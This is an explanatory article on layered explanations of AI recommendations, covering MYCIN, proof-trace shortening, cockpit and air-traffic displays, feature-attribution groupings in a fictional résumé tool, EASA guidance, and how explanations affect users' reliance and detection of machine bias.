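# Explaining AI recommendations at adjustable levels of detail, and whether this helps users catch machine bias

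## What is a layered explanation, and what is it meant to achieve?

Many AI systems recommend a diagnosis, a hire or a flight path, which a person then accepts, changes or rejects. A layered explanation gives that person the reasons for one recommendation at several levels of detail, from a one-line summary to the full calculation. It belongs to explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI outputs understandable to users.

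A fictional tool screens résumés for a payroll job. It scores each applicant out of 100 and recommends an interview at 60 or above. For an applicant who scores 62, the recruiter first sees a single line: "Interview: strong payroll experience." A click opens a short list of reasons: payroll experience and software skills raised the score, and a career gap lowered it. Another click opens the full calculation of the score.

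| Input | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting score, the same for everyone | 50 |
| Six years of payroll work | +14 |
| Two of the three software packages in the job advertisement | +7 |
| Bookkeeping certificate | +4 |
| Fourteen months without a job | −9 |
| Home 31 km from the office | −4 |
| **Score** | **62** |

All three layers describe the same score of 62. But a recruiter who reads only the top line won't learn that the tool deducted any points, and one who stops at the list won't learn that it counts distance from the office.

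### Detail and abstraction

A recommendation is an output that proposes a decision to someone who still has to make it. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) reviews research on people working with AI, largely with military operations in mind. It defines explanations as information about the rationale for an action or decision. They usually come after the decision and are meant to improve the other party's understanding of how the explainer reasons.

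Level of detail is how much information an explanation gives. Level of abstraction is how general its concepts are. For example, "experience" is more abstract than "six years of payroll work". People easily confuse the two because summaries tend to use general words, but a short explanation can be concrete, such as "Six years in payroll outweighed a fourteen-month gap". The tool's supplier could also write four abstract pages on how the tool balances "capability" against "dependability" without mentioning payroll or a date, which would do little to help a recruiter with a question about this applicant.

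Min, Hollan and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinction in *Making Abstraction Concrete*, after surveying 457 papers on interactive systems. They define an abstraction as a schema, or a choice of which things to represent and how they relate, and consider the amount of detail a separate design decision. They also warn against treating "high-level" as a fixed property. Program code looks abstract to a beginner but concrete to a proficient programmer. Similarly, "payroll experience" is a plain fact to the recruiter, but to the engineer who built the tool it may be shorthand for dozens of phrases the software looks for.

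An explanation can become more or less abstract without changing in length. In the experiments in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021), some explanations named individual websites and others named categories of website, and a list of either kind can be any length. The weighted comparison of cars in *Explaining Results of Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (2022) is closer to the résumé tool. At one level of its tree of attributes, the explanation is that safety ratings count against a Honda, but price and fuel efficiency more than make up for them. The explanation one level down uses narrower attributes and is an independent account of the same result, not a refinement of the first. So a further layer does not always give the same reasons in more detail, although it does in the résumé tool, where the short list leaves out some lines of the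 sum.

Early expert systems such as MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, explained a conclusion by printing the chain of rules behind it. The National Academies committee borrows the word "soliloquies" for explanations that lay out a system's entire train of reasoning. At best they contain more than the user wants to know, and at worst they rest on reasoning the user cannot follow. *A systematic review and taxonomy of explanations* (2020) notes that more detailed explanations are more informative but take more effort to read. Some designers respond by providing several levels of detail, which users explore as needed or the system selects to suit the context. In the design sessions that *Explainable recommendation* describes, participants were interested in having more than one level so that the information would not overwhelm them while they made a decision. This is evidence of what users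 want, but it doesn't show how layers affect their decisions.

### What the system is doing now, and why it produced a result

People who work alongside an AI system often need to know what it is doing now, as well as why it made a particular recommendation. The National Academies committee treats these as separate needs. Display transparency gives the user a real-time understanding of the system's actions, including its current state, its goals and what it will do next. Explainability covers the logic, factors or reasoning behind a past action or recommendation. In the résumé tool, a display transparency panel might show that the software has read 180 of 240 applications, has failed to open three files and is still using last year's job description. This information is useful, but it doesn't explain why a particular applicant got 62.

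The distinction matters most when time is short. A pilot whose software proposes a new flight path in mid-air cannot stop to read a breakdown of the reasons. The committee thinks decisions in fast-moving settings will rest mainly on display transparency. Explanations will mostly help with later decisions, by improving the user's mental model (the user's picture of how the system behaves). When people have time to read, as a recruiter with a morning to spend on forty applications does, both kinds of information can affect the current decision.

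Researchers disagree about how useful real-time displays can be. Some argue that they will matter more as systems keep learning, because what operators learned in training will go out of date. Others reply that nobody in combat has attention to spare, so users will have to learn how the system works beforehand in planning or afterwards in debriefing. The committee listed as an open question whether such information should come continuously, in sequence or on demand. An experiment in which people open layers at their leisure is therefore a decent guide to how layered explanations would work in recruitment, but a poor guide to their use in cockpits.

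### Reliance, and whose bias is whose

Reliance is what a user does with advice, while trust is an attitude. A recruiter may distrust the tool and still follow it because the queue is long. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance objectively, and they argue that measuring trust does not show whether people rely on AI well. Appropriate reliance means following the AI's advice when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Overreliance means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. Some definitions of overreliance are broader, such as the one in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which also covers handing an AI system a decision it should not have been given.

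A high success rate does not prove that someone relies on an AI appropriately. Suppose the résumé tool is right about 85 applicants in 100. A recruiter who accepts every recommendation gets 85 right without having judged anything. Overruling the tool improves on that only if the recruiter overrules more bad recommendations than good ones. A recruiter who overrules ten of the fifteen bad recommendations and five good ones gets 90 right, while one who overrules fifteen at random can expect to get about 75.

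Automation bias is the human tendency to favour a machine's advice over other evidence. It is one cause of overreliance; another is lacking the expertise to question the advice. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error that result from automation bias. In a commission error, the user follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an omission error, the user fails to act because the machine gave no prompt. A recruiter makes a commission error by interviewing someone because of a high score, even though the résumé plainly lacks a licence the job requires. Omission errors are probably harder to spot in hiring, as when a strong applicant is at the bottom of the list and nobody opens the file.

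Machine bias is any systematic error or unfair pattern in a system's outputs that comes from its data, design or learning. It need not involve discrimination. The National Academies committee gives the example of a military system that learned one adversary's tactics and performs badly against another. In hiring, the usual worry is that software learns from past decisions and reproduces the prejudice in them. The committee judges that such biases may often be hidden and that users may be completely unaware of them.

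The user's own prejudice is separate from automation bias, but the two can occur together. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) discusses what earlier researchers named selective adherence, the tendency to follow an algorithm's advice more readily when it fits a stereotype one already holds. A recruiter might therefore overrule the tool quite often but still accept its unfair scores because they seem right.

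The committee cites studies in which people were 30 to 60 per cent more likely to make errors when an AI system gave them wrong advice than when they had no advice. People tend to start from the recommendation and then look for reasons to agree or disagree with it, which is hard to reconcile with the common view of the human as an independent check on the machine.

### Better reliance and exposed bias

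Designers and researchers have two hopes for layered explanations. The first is that they will help users judge when to rely on a recommendation. If the recruiter can see that six years of payroll work earned 14 points, they can check the résumé for those six years. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* states that the benefit of an explanation depends largely on whether it lets users verify that the output is correct. Layers are supposed to make checking practical by letting users take a quick look at ordinary cases and see the full calculation for odd ones.

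Many people also hope that explanations will expose machine bias. In *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023) reviewed 175 articles and identified seven typical claims, including that explanations let people report unfairness, trace its sources and reduce it. The usual reasoning is that if a model uses gender or ethnicity, an explanation will show it. Deck and colleagues found many of the claims vague about how this would work. They also noted that a low weight on a sensitive input does not establish that a model treats groups equally, since other inputs may carry the same information.

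In the résumé tool, the career gap is missing from the top line but visible in the list, so a recruiter who opens the list has a chance to object to it. The recruiter may still not see a bias in it.

If the software misreads a date and credits an applicant with one year of payroll work instead of six, an attentive recruiter will see that the breakdown doesn't match the résumé and correct the score. But suppose the tool takes 9 points from everyone who has spent more than a year out of work, and that such gaps have nothing to do with how well people run a payroll. The recruiter then has nothing to correct, because the applicant was out of work for fourteen months and the arithmetic is right. The recommendation is also right in this case, since a score of 62 still earns an interview.

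The harm becomes visible only when many cases are compared. Suppose that 30 of every 100 women who apply have such a gap, perhaps after having children, and 10 of every 100 men do. Women then lose 2.7 points on average and men lose 0.9, but no applicant's breakdown shows these averages. Applicants with a gap who would otherwise have scored between 60 and 68 fall below the line, and more of them are women, though each person's explanation is accurate. A recruiter might restore the 9 points for one applicant who gave a good reason for the gap, and think of that case as an exception.

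The experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach suggests that people can correct scores without seeing the pattern behind them. They asked 260 German speakers to review job applicants using a simulated hiring algorithm, which gave each applicant a score from 0 to 100 per cent that participants could change. For half of the participants, the algorithm scored applicants with Turkish names and photographs about 10 per cent below equally qualified Germans and never put them in the final selection. These participants made somewhat larger corrections on average than the other group (11.8 against 9.5) and were more often dissatisfied with the final selection. Yet when asked directly, only 54 of the 130 said that the algorithm had favoured German applicants. Fifteen of the 130 who had used the unbiased version said the same, so a few of the 54 may have been guessing.

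Participants who made larger corrections to the biased scores were no more likely to report the bias. The researchers suggest that some people may have fixed errors without recognising that they all affected one group, or may have seen the unequal treatment but not called it bias. Dissatisfaction with the final selection for the manager's job was a better predictor of reporting than the size of the corrections. Of the 83 people who disliked the selection, 43 reported the bias, compared with 11 of the 47 who were content with it. Layered explanations might have helped, since most participants had no experience in human resources and the scores came with no explanation.

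They might also have helped with some biases and not others. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), explanations alone helped people notice unfairness when the bias was direct, but not when it worked through a proxy (an input that carries information about another, as the career gap does about gender in the example above). Suspecting a bias also doesn't guarantee better decisions. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) concluded that explanations built on a model's inputs are not a reliable way to make outcomes fairer. In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, an account of the same study, Gallaga reports that people overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often when the explanation highlighted gender than when it highlighted task-relevant material, but those overrides were no more accurate.

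## How can one recommendation be explained at several levels of detail?

Stanford researchers built MYCIN to advise doctors on bacterial infections and which antibiotics to use. Its knowledge consisted of several hundred if-then rules. For example, if a bacterium had a certain shape, took up a certain stain and grew without oxygen, then it probably belonged to a certain family. The program worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying the bacterium. It looked for rules that could achieve that goal, tried to establish each rule's conditions, and asked the doctor for anything it could not derive from other rules.

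This method made explanations easy to produce. A doctor who wondered why MYCIN had asked a question could type "why" to see the rule it was trying to apply. Typing "why" again showed the rule that depended on that one, and so on up to the goal. The doctor could also type "how" to see the rules behind a conclusion, then ask how MYCIN had established any of their conditions.

MYCIN gave explanations on demand, one step at a time, but every step came at the same level of detail. The doctor could read more rules or fewer, but could not get a short summary of what twenty rules added up to. The rules also left out much of the medical knowledge behind them. William Clancey, who built a teaching program on top of MYCIN, pointed to a rule against giving tetracycline to children under eight. The rule exists because the drug stains developing teeth, but the trace could show only that MYCIN had applied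 it. The program worked without this reason, so the rules didn't include it.

### Shortening a proof

Some of the best evidence on how people react to full traces comes from a much later system, Consensus, which Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024) worked with in *Explainable agency*. Consensus uses formal logic to detect events such as illegal fishing from ship-tracking data and typed reports. For each conclusion, it can produce a proof trace, a record of every inference. An engineer can use the trace to find faults, but an intelligence analyst with a decision to make cannot easily interpret it. The researchers therefore wrote software that shortens the trace in stages.

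The software first sorts the contents of the trace into four types: facts a user told the system, background knowledge such as maritime zone boundaries, inference rules, and conclusions. It then joins them in a graph, with arrows from facts and rules to what they support.

Suppose the system concludes that a woman is at a certain position at sea, because a user has reported that she is aboard a yacht and the yacht is there. The full trace gives the report that she is aboard, then infers from the report that she is aboard. It joins this fact to the yacht's position with a logical "and", cites a rule that a thing connected to another thing shares its position, and ends with her position. Three operations cut this down:

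1. *Flatten Logic* removes the restatement of the report and the "and" step.
2. *Flatten Rules* removes the rule about shared positions, which leaves two facts and a conclusion.
3. *Filter Knowledge* removes background facts that the reader probably knows or does not need, and reconnects the graph around the holes.

Each operation produces a new layer on top of the previous one. What remains is meant to be enough for a reader to reach the same conclusion. This is easy with the yacht, since anyone can supply the missing rule, but harder when the rule is a legal definition.

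Blom and colleagues showed pairs of layers side by side to 123 online participants, 111 of whom they kept in the analysis, and to five people with a defence background. The scenarios involved crimes at sea and, for the online group, also weather events. Participants rated both explanations on seven-point scales for qualities such as completeness and sufficient detail, and usually rated the more detailed one higher.

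The full trace was an exception, as its ratings did not differ significantly from those of the version processed with *Flatten Logic*. About 65 per cent of the people who compared the two said the full trace contained nothing extra that helped them understand the conclusion, and many called it repetitive. Participants were also unimpressed by some of the background knowledge, such as the fact, included in one explanation of a predicted heatwave, that 35 degrees is greater than 24 and 25.

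Readers liked the inference rules more, which the researchers printed as footnotes. These rules showed how the separate facts fitted together, for instance why certain conditions produce fog. One of the defence experts needed the footnote on "illegal fishing activities" because the legal definition does not require catching a fish. On this evidence, a designer should drop the restatements, keep most of the rules, and decide about background knowledge according to who is reading. The software makes its cuts in a different order. However, the study measured satisfaction and did not have participants make decisions that could be right or wrong.

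### From the purpose down to the parts

A shortened proof starts from what the computer did, but designers can also start from the user's work and consider what they need to know at each moment.

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen developed the abstraction hierarchy to describe complex technical systems, from their overall purpose at the top to their physical parts at the bottom. Readers can move down the hierarchy to see how the system achieves something, and up to see what it is for. *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) applies this method to a future fighter cockpit, where a pilot supervises several drones and an automated planner proposes missions for them. The pilot has to monitor the current plan, choose between alternatives when problems arise, and adapt a proposal if necessary.

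Together with military pilots, the researchers analysed the functions and components that this work involves. They then arranged everything that describes a mission plan in five levels:

1. the expected success rate of the whole mission;
2. compliance with the mission's objectives, and the level of risk;
3. tasking, timing and use of resources, which belong to compliance, and the separate risks to the pilot's own aircraft, the drones and friendly forces, along with the risk of an accident;
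4. physical functions, such as flight performance and weapon performance;
5. physical elements, such as the state of the engines and hydraulics.

Last, they decided what to display and when. The top three levels stay on the screen, with bars for the percentages and a small icon for each item on the third level. An icon is light grey when there is no problem, yellow for a moderate problem and red for a serious one. The pilot clicks on an icon to open the details underneath. The timing icon, for example, opens a schedule of every drone's tasks.

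In one of their illustrations, the expected success rate is only 40 per cent. The level below shows 60 per cent compliance and 80 per cent risk, and red icons one level further down point to the assignment of tasks and the danger to the drones. A pilot can follow these levels in a few seconds, but would have to know the formula that combines 60 and 80 into 40 to check the result. The levels also describe what the plan will probably achieve, not how the planner arrived at it. In the National Academies committee's terms, they are closer to display transparency than to an explanation, though a pilot choosing between two plans may need little more.

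In this design, the explanation becomes more concrete and longer from top to bottom. Ernst and colleagues had not yet evaluated it with fighter pilots when they published it. In simulations, airline and drone pilots using earlier displays of the same kind identified abnormal states accurately and rated the displays as clear.

### Layers with a time limit

Construal level theory, from social psychology, proposes that people think about distant things in abstract terms and near things in concrete ones. The distance can be in time, space, social relations or likelihood. McDermott and Folds (2022), in *Construal level theory in the design of informational systems*, used the theory to organise information in military command systems into layers. They compare these layers to different accounts of the same baseball game. A casual follower wants the final score, others want each player's statistics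 or a summary of the key plays, and an analyst looking for trends may want every pitch.

One scheme for reporting on a mission has six levels, each adding to the one above it. The top level gives the outcome and the main indicators, and should take about ten seconds to understand. The second adds the main causes and takes about thirty seconds. Lower levels add the full causal model, then the measurements and their history. The last level adds all the anomalies and alternatives considered, and takes more than an hour.

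Air traffic controllers do not have an hour for an explanation, so Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues (2025) cut the scheme down in *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces*. Their version is for the Intelligent Sequence Assistant, a control tower tool that recommends the order in which aircraft should land and take off at Alicante, a single-runway airport in Spain. They first studied how controllers decide on a sequence and when they need information. They picked out what was critical for those decisions, sorted the explanations into the original levels, and then dropped some levels and shortened the times. After showing the result to controllers, they removed what the controllers found unnecessary, which left four levels.

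| Level | What the controller can see | When | Time to take it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overview of expected arrivals and departures | Before or during operations | Under 5 seconds |
| 2 | The recommended change of sequence, with a brief reason | During operations | Under 10 seconds |
| 3 | The data and steps that led to the change | During operations | Under 1 minute |
| 4 | A log of all changes in the session | Afterwards | 1 to 5 minutes |

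Two calculations produce the recommendation. A machine-learning model estimates how many seconds each arriving aircraft needs until it lands, and an optimisation program then looks for the order that gets all the traffic on and off the runway soonest. If an aircraft slows down unexpectedly or another starts its engines, the next run may produce a different order. A separate set of rules generates the explanations by filling in standard phrases.

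The controller hovers over an aircraft's place in the sequence to read the brief reason, and clicks to open the data. The designers tried several wordings for the brief reason and chose the shortest, which gives the time when the aircraft is due to use the runway. If two aircraft swap places, the phrase adds the new position. It is quick to read but explains little, because the expected time is itself a result of the optimisation. A controller who wonders why an aircraft has dropped to second place learns when it should land and which aircraft is now first, but must click to find out what caused the change.

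Time pressure also explains these design choices better than psychological distance does. Under the psychological theory, a controller in the middle of a busy hour should get concrete, detailed information, because the controller is so close to events. The design offers only a few words at that point, because there are only seconds to spare, and saves the full log for after the shift, when the events are further away. The times in the table are design targets, and controllers had tried only simple early prototypes. Venditti and colleagues planned a test with a realistic version for the end of 2025.

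### What, why and what if

In the designs so far, a lower layer mostly gives a fuller answer to the same question. Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*, propose layers that answer different questions. They start from situation awareness, a concept that researchers first developed for pilots. In Mica Endsley's widely used definition it has three parts: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and anticipating what will happen next. Sanneman and Shah turn these into three levels of explanation:

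- *Level 1* covers what the AI system did or is doing, including its inputs and outputs.
- *Level 2* covers why it did so, and how this relates to its goals.
- *Level 3* covers what it will do next, what it would do in other circumstances, or what would have to change for a different result.

For the applicant who scored 62 in the earlier table, Level 1 is the score, the recommendation and the facts the tool read from the résumé. Level 2 is the list of points. At Level 3, the recruiter could learn that without the bookkeeping certificate the score would have been 58 and the tool would not have recommended an interview. Anyone could work this out from the Level 2 list, because the tool only adds and subtracts. With a more complicated model, the reasons for one decision may not be enough to predict another, so designers have to provide the prediction separately.

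A designer who adopts this framework still has to decide how much detail to give at each level, because the levels don't measure detail. A printout of everything a robot's sensors recorded is Level 1 and could run to many pages, while a useful Level 3 explanation might be a single sentence.

Sanneman and Shah recommend using goal-directed task analysis to find out what users need. The designer lists a person's main goals, breaks them into smaller ones, identifies the decisions that each requires, and writes down the information that each decision depends on, at all three levels. They illustrate this with an imaginary rover that searches another planet for water. An engineer is responsible for the rover's health and a scientist for its research. Both need to know which scientific tasks the rover has planned, but otherwise each gets only the information for their own job.

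The same lists can serve as a test. During a simulated mission, the experimenter stops the action at random moments and asks the engineer what the battery level is, how much power the rover needs to reach the next site, and whether it has enough to get there and complete the task. The answers are right or wrong, so the method measures what users have understood, which satisfaction ratings do not. An engineer who answers all three questions correctly might still make a poor decision, and Sanneman and Shah recommend also measuring the performance of the whole team.

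### Adding up the inputs

Many current AI systems have no rules to trace. A machine-learning model may combine hundreds of inputs in calculations that mean nothing to a reader individually. Feature attribution instead calculates each input's contribution, meaning how far it moved the output. With some methods, including the widely used SHAP, a starting value plus all the contributions equals the output. Designers can then sort the inputs into groups with names that users will recognise and add up the contributions in each group. The user sees the result at the top, the groups in the middle and the individual inputs at the bottom.

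Suppose the supplier of the résumé tool releases a new version that also counts a skills test, a referral from a current employee and the applicant's postcode. It still starts everyone at 50 and recommends an interview at 60 or above. One applicant gets 12 points for experience, 9 for the skills test and 4 for a referral. The tool takes off 8 points for an employment gap and 5 for the postcode, so the score is again 62.

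| Middle layer | Points | Full layer |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifications | +21 | Experience +12, skills test +9 |
| Career history | −8 | Employment gap −8 |
| Background | −1 | Referral +4, postcode −5 |

The middle layer is correct (50 plus 21, minus 8, minus 1 makes 62), but it almost hides the postcode penalty. A recruiter who stops there will think background hardly mattered, when it raised the score by 4 points and lowered it by 5. Only the full layer shows that the tool marks people down for where they live.

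Another applicant has the same record and postcode but no referral. This applicant scores 58 and gets no interview, and the middle layer shows "Background −5". The model treats the postcode the same way for both applicants, but whether the recruiter has a reason to ask about it depends on whether the applicant has a referral.

The choice of groups matters just as much. If the supplier had counted a referral as a qualification, the first applicant's middle layer would show qualifications +25, career history −8 and postcode −5, and the penalty would be visible without any change to the model. An engineer might choose between these groupings without thinking of it as a decision about fairness.

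Designers can also shorten a list by the size of each contribution instead of by topic. Sanneman and Shah give the example of LIME, an attribution method that lets the designer limit how many inputs an explanation includes. With a limit of three, the explanation here would list the largest contributions, which are experience, the skills test and the employment gap. The other inputs add up to −1, and the postcode would again be hidden among them.

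One remedy is to show each group's additions and deductions separately, as in "Background +4, −5". Another is to give certain inputs their own line, however small their effect. That would work for postcode, which many people already regard with suspicion, but somebody has to list such inputs in advance.

### Summaries of written reasoning

Language models can explain recommendations in ordinary prose. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps are often much longer than the answer itself. A developer can present this reasoning in layers by having a model summarize it, then showing the summary with an option to expand it. When OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, ChatGPT displayed a summary of the reasoning, but OpenAI withheld the original text. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 and let users read the reasoning in full.

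In the ChatGPT design, therefore, users who opened the lower layer found another summary, which they could not compare with the original text. This matters more for prose than for points, because a group's total can be calculated from its parts, whereas a language model writing a summary may leave out a doubt or obscure a reversal in the reasoning. The original text may also be an inaccurate account of what produced the answer.

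Sources can also form the bottom layer. Many chatbots that search the web link their statements to the pages behind them. A résumé tool could do the same by linking "strong payroll experience" to the lines of the résumé that list the applicant's jobs. The recruiter could check the claim in seconds, but the link would not show how much that experience counted towards the recommendation, or what other factors did.

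Links help a user check the system's output about the applicant, while attributions are meant to show how the system used the information. A supplier could offer both, and a recruiter who suspects an error would probably want the links first.

### Who opens the next layer?

Once the layers exist, designers have to decide who sees which of them and when.

An interface can show everything at once. The résumé tool has five contributions, which fit on five lines next to the score, so there is little reason to hide any of them. This is harder with a complicated system. Ecological interface design, an approach to displays for complex machinery, keeps every level of the abstraction hierarchy in view. A "dark" display instead shows only departures from normal. Ernst and colleagues combined the two to give pilots a constant overview without cluttering the cockpit.

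A system can also present the layers in a fixed order. In the Alicante tower, for instance, the log comes after the shift because nobody could study it while directing traffic. A hiring system might show the one-line summary, then the list of reasons, and only then let the recruiter accept the recommendation. This ensures that the list at least appears on the screen, but it adds a step to every case, including the many where the recruiter has no use for the list.

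On-demand explanation lets users choose how much detail to see. McDermott and Folds describe how the navigation app Waze handles an accident on the road ahead. The driver can accept the new route, check the accident's location and type, or read other drivers' comments. RIMA, a research system that recommends content, also offers users this choice. This approach relies on people noticing when a case is unusual, and a recruiter who reads "Background −1" has no particular reason to click on it.

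In an adaptive explanation, the system chooses the level of detail. Venditti and colleagues suggest that a future tool might base this choice on an estimate of a controller's mental load. Sanneman and Shah distinguish the load of absorbing a single message from the load of handling many messages in a given period alongside other work. A system could keep both loads manageable and still choose badly. For example, if it gives a tired recruiter the shortest explanation for the thirty-eighth application of the morning, it reduces the effort of reading just when the recruiter is least inclined to check anything.

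Designers often combine these methods. The fighter display shows three levels permanently and two on demand, and an adaptive system can include a button for more detail.

### What the European aviation regulator asks for

EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, has published guidance on many of these choices. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, sets objectives for companies seeking approval for AI systems that assist people or work alongside them. The document is not binding, but it gives companies an early view of what the agency is likely to expect.

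One objective is for the company to define the "level of abstraction" of the explanations. EASA uses this phrase to mean the degree of detail, whereas Min and colleagues treat abstraction and detail as separate ideas. The company should consider the task, the situation, the user's expertise and users' general trust in the system. A novice may need advice and detail that an experienced pilot does not. Explanations should be concise in an emergency and can be more detailed in quiet periods. EASA expects companies to weigh the user's understanding against the effort of reading.

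EASA observes that users who trust a system may accept less detail, while those who distrust it may ask for more. This is plausible, but basing a design on it could be risky. People who trust a system too much are the most likely to follow it when it is wrong, and they would get the least information for checking it. Sanneman and Shah argue that explanations should bring users' trust into line with what the system can do, which would sometimes mean giving a contented user more information than they want.

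EASA's objective is that users should be able to adjust the level of abstraction "where a customisation capability is available", so it does not require every system to offer customisation. The accompanying guidance describes three ways to tailor the detail: the designer can set a default during development, users can choose a setting in advance, or the system can adapt to the context within limits the designer has fixed.

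That condition does not apply to access on request. EASA wants companies to design their systems so that users can get an explanation, or more detail about one, when they need it. A company that follows Issue 02 could therefore offer one default level with no settings, as long as the user can ask for more.

The company should also define when explanations become available. If an AI system can lower the landing gear, for example, the crew should know beforehand, because lowering the gear affects how the aircraft flies and could startle them. In a time-critical situation, the explanation may have to come afterwards. EASA also counts training as a kind of explanation. Pilots who have learned how a system works can often interpret its behaviour without reading anything during the flight.

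The guidance also defines a relevant explanation as one that lets the user assess whether the decision or action is appropriate. It might include the system's goal, the context it took into account, the sources of its data, any trade-off it made between safety and cost, and the steps or weights behind the result. These are examples, and EASA lets the company decide which of them belong in a brief explanation and which the user should have to ask for. The guidance therefore doesn't make the postcode problem any less likely.

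EASA published a proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August. According to the announcement (EASA, 2026), the main additions are further techniques, including reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. The announcement mentions no change to the objectives on abstraction or customisation. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the proposal's opening chapters, describes the aim of explanations for operational users in familiar terms, as giving them the right information at the right level of detail and the right moment.

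EASA plans to base its binding AI rules on Issue 02. In November 2025, it proposed a first set of detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) still described Issue 03 as a proposal and stated the general principle that the level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context.

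## Do explanations help people follow good advice and overrule bad advice?

EASA wants explanations that let users assess whether a recommendation is appropriate. Researchers test this by giving some people an AI system's recommendation alone and others the same recommendation with reasons, then comparing their decisions. If most of the advice is right, explanations can raise accuracy merely by persuading people to accept more of it, so better accuracy alone doesn't show that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

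### Measuring reliance

The simplest method is to count how often people agree with right advice and disagree with wrong advice. But a recruiter who had already decided to interview an applicant isn't relying on a tool that recommends the same thing, and if both make the same mistake, the tool may not have caused it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore have people decide twice, before and after seeing the advice. They count only the cases in which the first decision differed from the advice, and calculate two rates:

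- *Relative AI reliance*: of the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched.
- *Relative self-reliance*: of the cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

Suppose recruiters disagree with the résumé tool about 50 applicants. The tool is right about 30 of them, and the recruiters are right about the other 20. One group of recruiters sees only the tool's recommendations, and a similar group also sees explanations.

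| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the tool's right advice (30 cases) | 21 (70%) | 27 (90%) |
| Held firm against its wrong advice (20 cases) | 8 (40%) | 5 (25%) |
| Right decisions in the end (50 cases) | 29 | 32 |

With explanations, recruiters make six more correct decisions because they accept good advice, and three more wrong ones because they abandon a correct initial answer to follow bad advice. Their overall accuracy rises, even though they resist bad advice less often.

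A recruiter who always accepted the tool's advice would get 30 of the 50 right. The group without explanations does slightly worse than that, and the group with explanations does slightly better. Complementary performance is researchers' term for when a person and an AI together do better than either would alone.

The result depends heavily on how often the tool is wrong. If the percentages stay the same but the tool is right about only 10 of the disputed applicants and the recruiters about 40, the recruiters make 23 right decisions without explanations (7 switches and 16 refusals) and 19 with them. That is a loss of four, compared with a gain of three in the earlier example. A gain in accuracy in one experiment may therefore not carry over to a workplace where the AI makes more mistakes.

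*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues against judging reliance by outcomes. Suppose two people with identical details apply for a loan, and the AI makes the same recommendation for both. One repays and the other defaults. Judged by outcomes, a loan officer who followed the advice both times relied on it appropriately once and inappropriately once, although nothing distinguished the two applications. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether the officer deferred to whichever was more likely to be right, the human or the AI. This is fairer to the officer but harder to score, because someone has to estimate those chances. Most experimenters avoid the problem by choosing tasks with a definite answer, which hiring seldom has.

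### Better judgement or a lower threshold?

People may switch more often because they have become better at recognising good advice or readier to accept any advice. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates these possibilities. It starts from the hit rate, H, which is how often someone says yes when yes is correct, and the false alarm rate, F, which is how often they say yes when it isn't.

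- *Sensitivity*, the ability to tell the two kinds of case apart: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)
- *Decision threshold*, the amount of evidence a person requires before saying yes: c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1 and 16 per cent becomes about −1. Someone who only guesses has a d′ of 0. The value of c is positive for someone who is reluctant to say yes and negative for someone who says yes readily.

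For example, two recruiters each assess 100 suitable and 100 unsuitable applicants. The cautious one interviews 69 of the suitable applicants and 16 of the unsuitable ones, and the generous one interviews 84 and 31. Each makes 153 right decisions out of 200 and has a d′ of about 1.5, but the cautious recruiter's threshold is +0.25 and the generous one's is −0.25. They therefore make different mistakes, which their accuracy doesn't show. The cautious recruiter turns away 31 suitable people, while the generous one turns away 16 but spends time interviewing 31 unsuitable people.

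Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a difference of this kind among people who used AI advice. Their 290 participants judged whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words, which included misleading cues. A control group worked without AI. Three groups received recommendations that were right 70 per cent of the time. One of these got only the recommendations, one also got explanations and signs of uncertainty, and one could also explore other interpretations. A fifth group explored the evidence without any recommendation.

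The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or sensitivity. But all three groups that received recommendations had lower thresholds than the control group, by 0.19 for recommendations alone, 0.34 with explanations and 0.21 with the chance to explore the evidence. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had a threshold close to the control group's. But they took the longest, at 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who got only a recommendation.

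Whether a lower threshold is better or worse depends on which mistake does more harm. Benk and Miller have in mind a forensic analyst searching for suspects, where saying yes too readily means accusing innocent people. The control group was very cautious (its c was about 1.16), so people with recommendations were less cautious but not reckless. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their thresholds were no different, so their knowledge did not prevent the shift toward saying yes.

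The group with explanations moved furthest, but the researchers compared each group with people who had no AI, not with people who had recommendations alone. The study therefore doesn't establish that the explanations caused the extra movement. The group with explanations also saw signs of uncertainty, which may have had their own effect.

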